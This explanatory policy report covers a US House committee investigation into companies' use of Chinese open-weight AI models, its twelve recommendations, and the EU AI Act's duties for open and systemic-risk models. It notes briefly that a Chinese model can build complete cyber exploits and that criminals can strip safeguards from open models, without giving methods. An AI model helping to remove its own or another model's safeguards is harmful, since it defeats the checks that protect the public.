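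On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that the United States has no open alternative that competes on both price and performance.

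The chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. American carriers bought its products because they were cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace them. The chairmen fear that companies will come to depend on Chinese models, whose developers are losing money, receive state support and have begun to add stricter licence terms for some large customers. A downloaded model is less vulnerable than a phone network in one respect, because the buyer can keep running it if the supplier cuts off support, but falling behind on new versions could still hurt the buyer.

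The report also raises a security concern. In September, an American developer found that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been released to selected users five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month lag is within the range UK testers had already estimated, so the main change is that a five-month-old model can now be more dangerous.

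Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require companies to keep a list of the AI components in their products, and evaluate Chinese models systematically. They also want an American initiative to build open-weight models.

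The last recommendation shows that the report doesn't oppose open weights. If companies switched to American open models, its concerns about dependence on China and hidden behaviour in Chinese models would largely disappear, but its concern about cyberattacks would remain, because criminals can remove the safeguards from an American open model just as easily. A programme that produced a cheap and very capable American model would raise the same question about release that NTIA considered in 2024, but for a more dangerous model.

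Most of the cheap models behind the recent shift on OpenRouter are Chinese, so under the recommendations, companies that do federal work would also lose much of the potential saving until an American model matched the Chinese ones.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to a model's risk, whichever country it comes from. Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, are exempt from preparing some of the technical documentation that closed developers must give regulators and customers. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

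The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them (including against attacks), assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act's original timetable allowed the Commission to start issuing fines a year later.

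This is closer to tiered release than to a ban, since the Act has no general rule against publishing the weights of a capable model. Some of the duties are hard to apply to open models, however, because a developer can't report an incident it never hears about or tighten a filter that users have removed. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code instead encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that will build on the model.

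The computing threshold is also a rough measure of danger. It covers very large models regardless of what they can do, but could miss a smaller model that learned dangerous skills efficiently, for example by training on a stronger model's output. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but if its weights were already public, the designation would affect only later versions.
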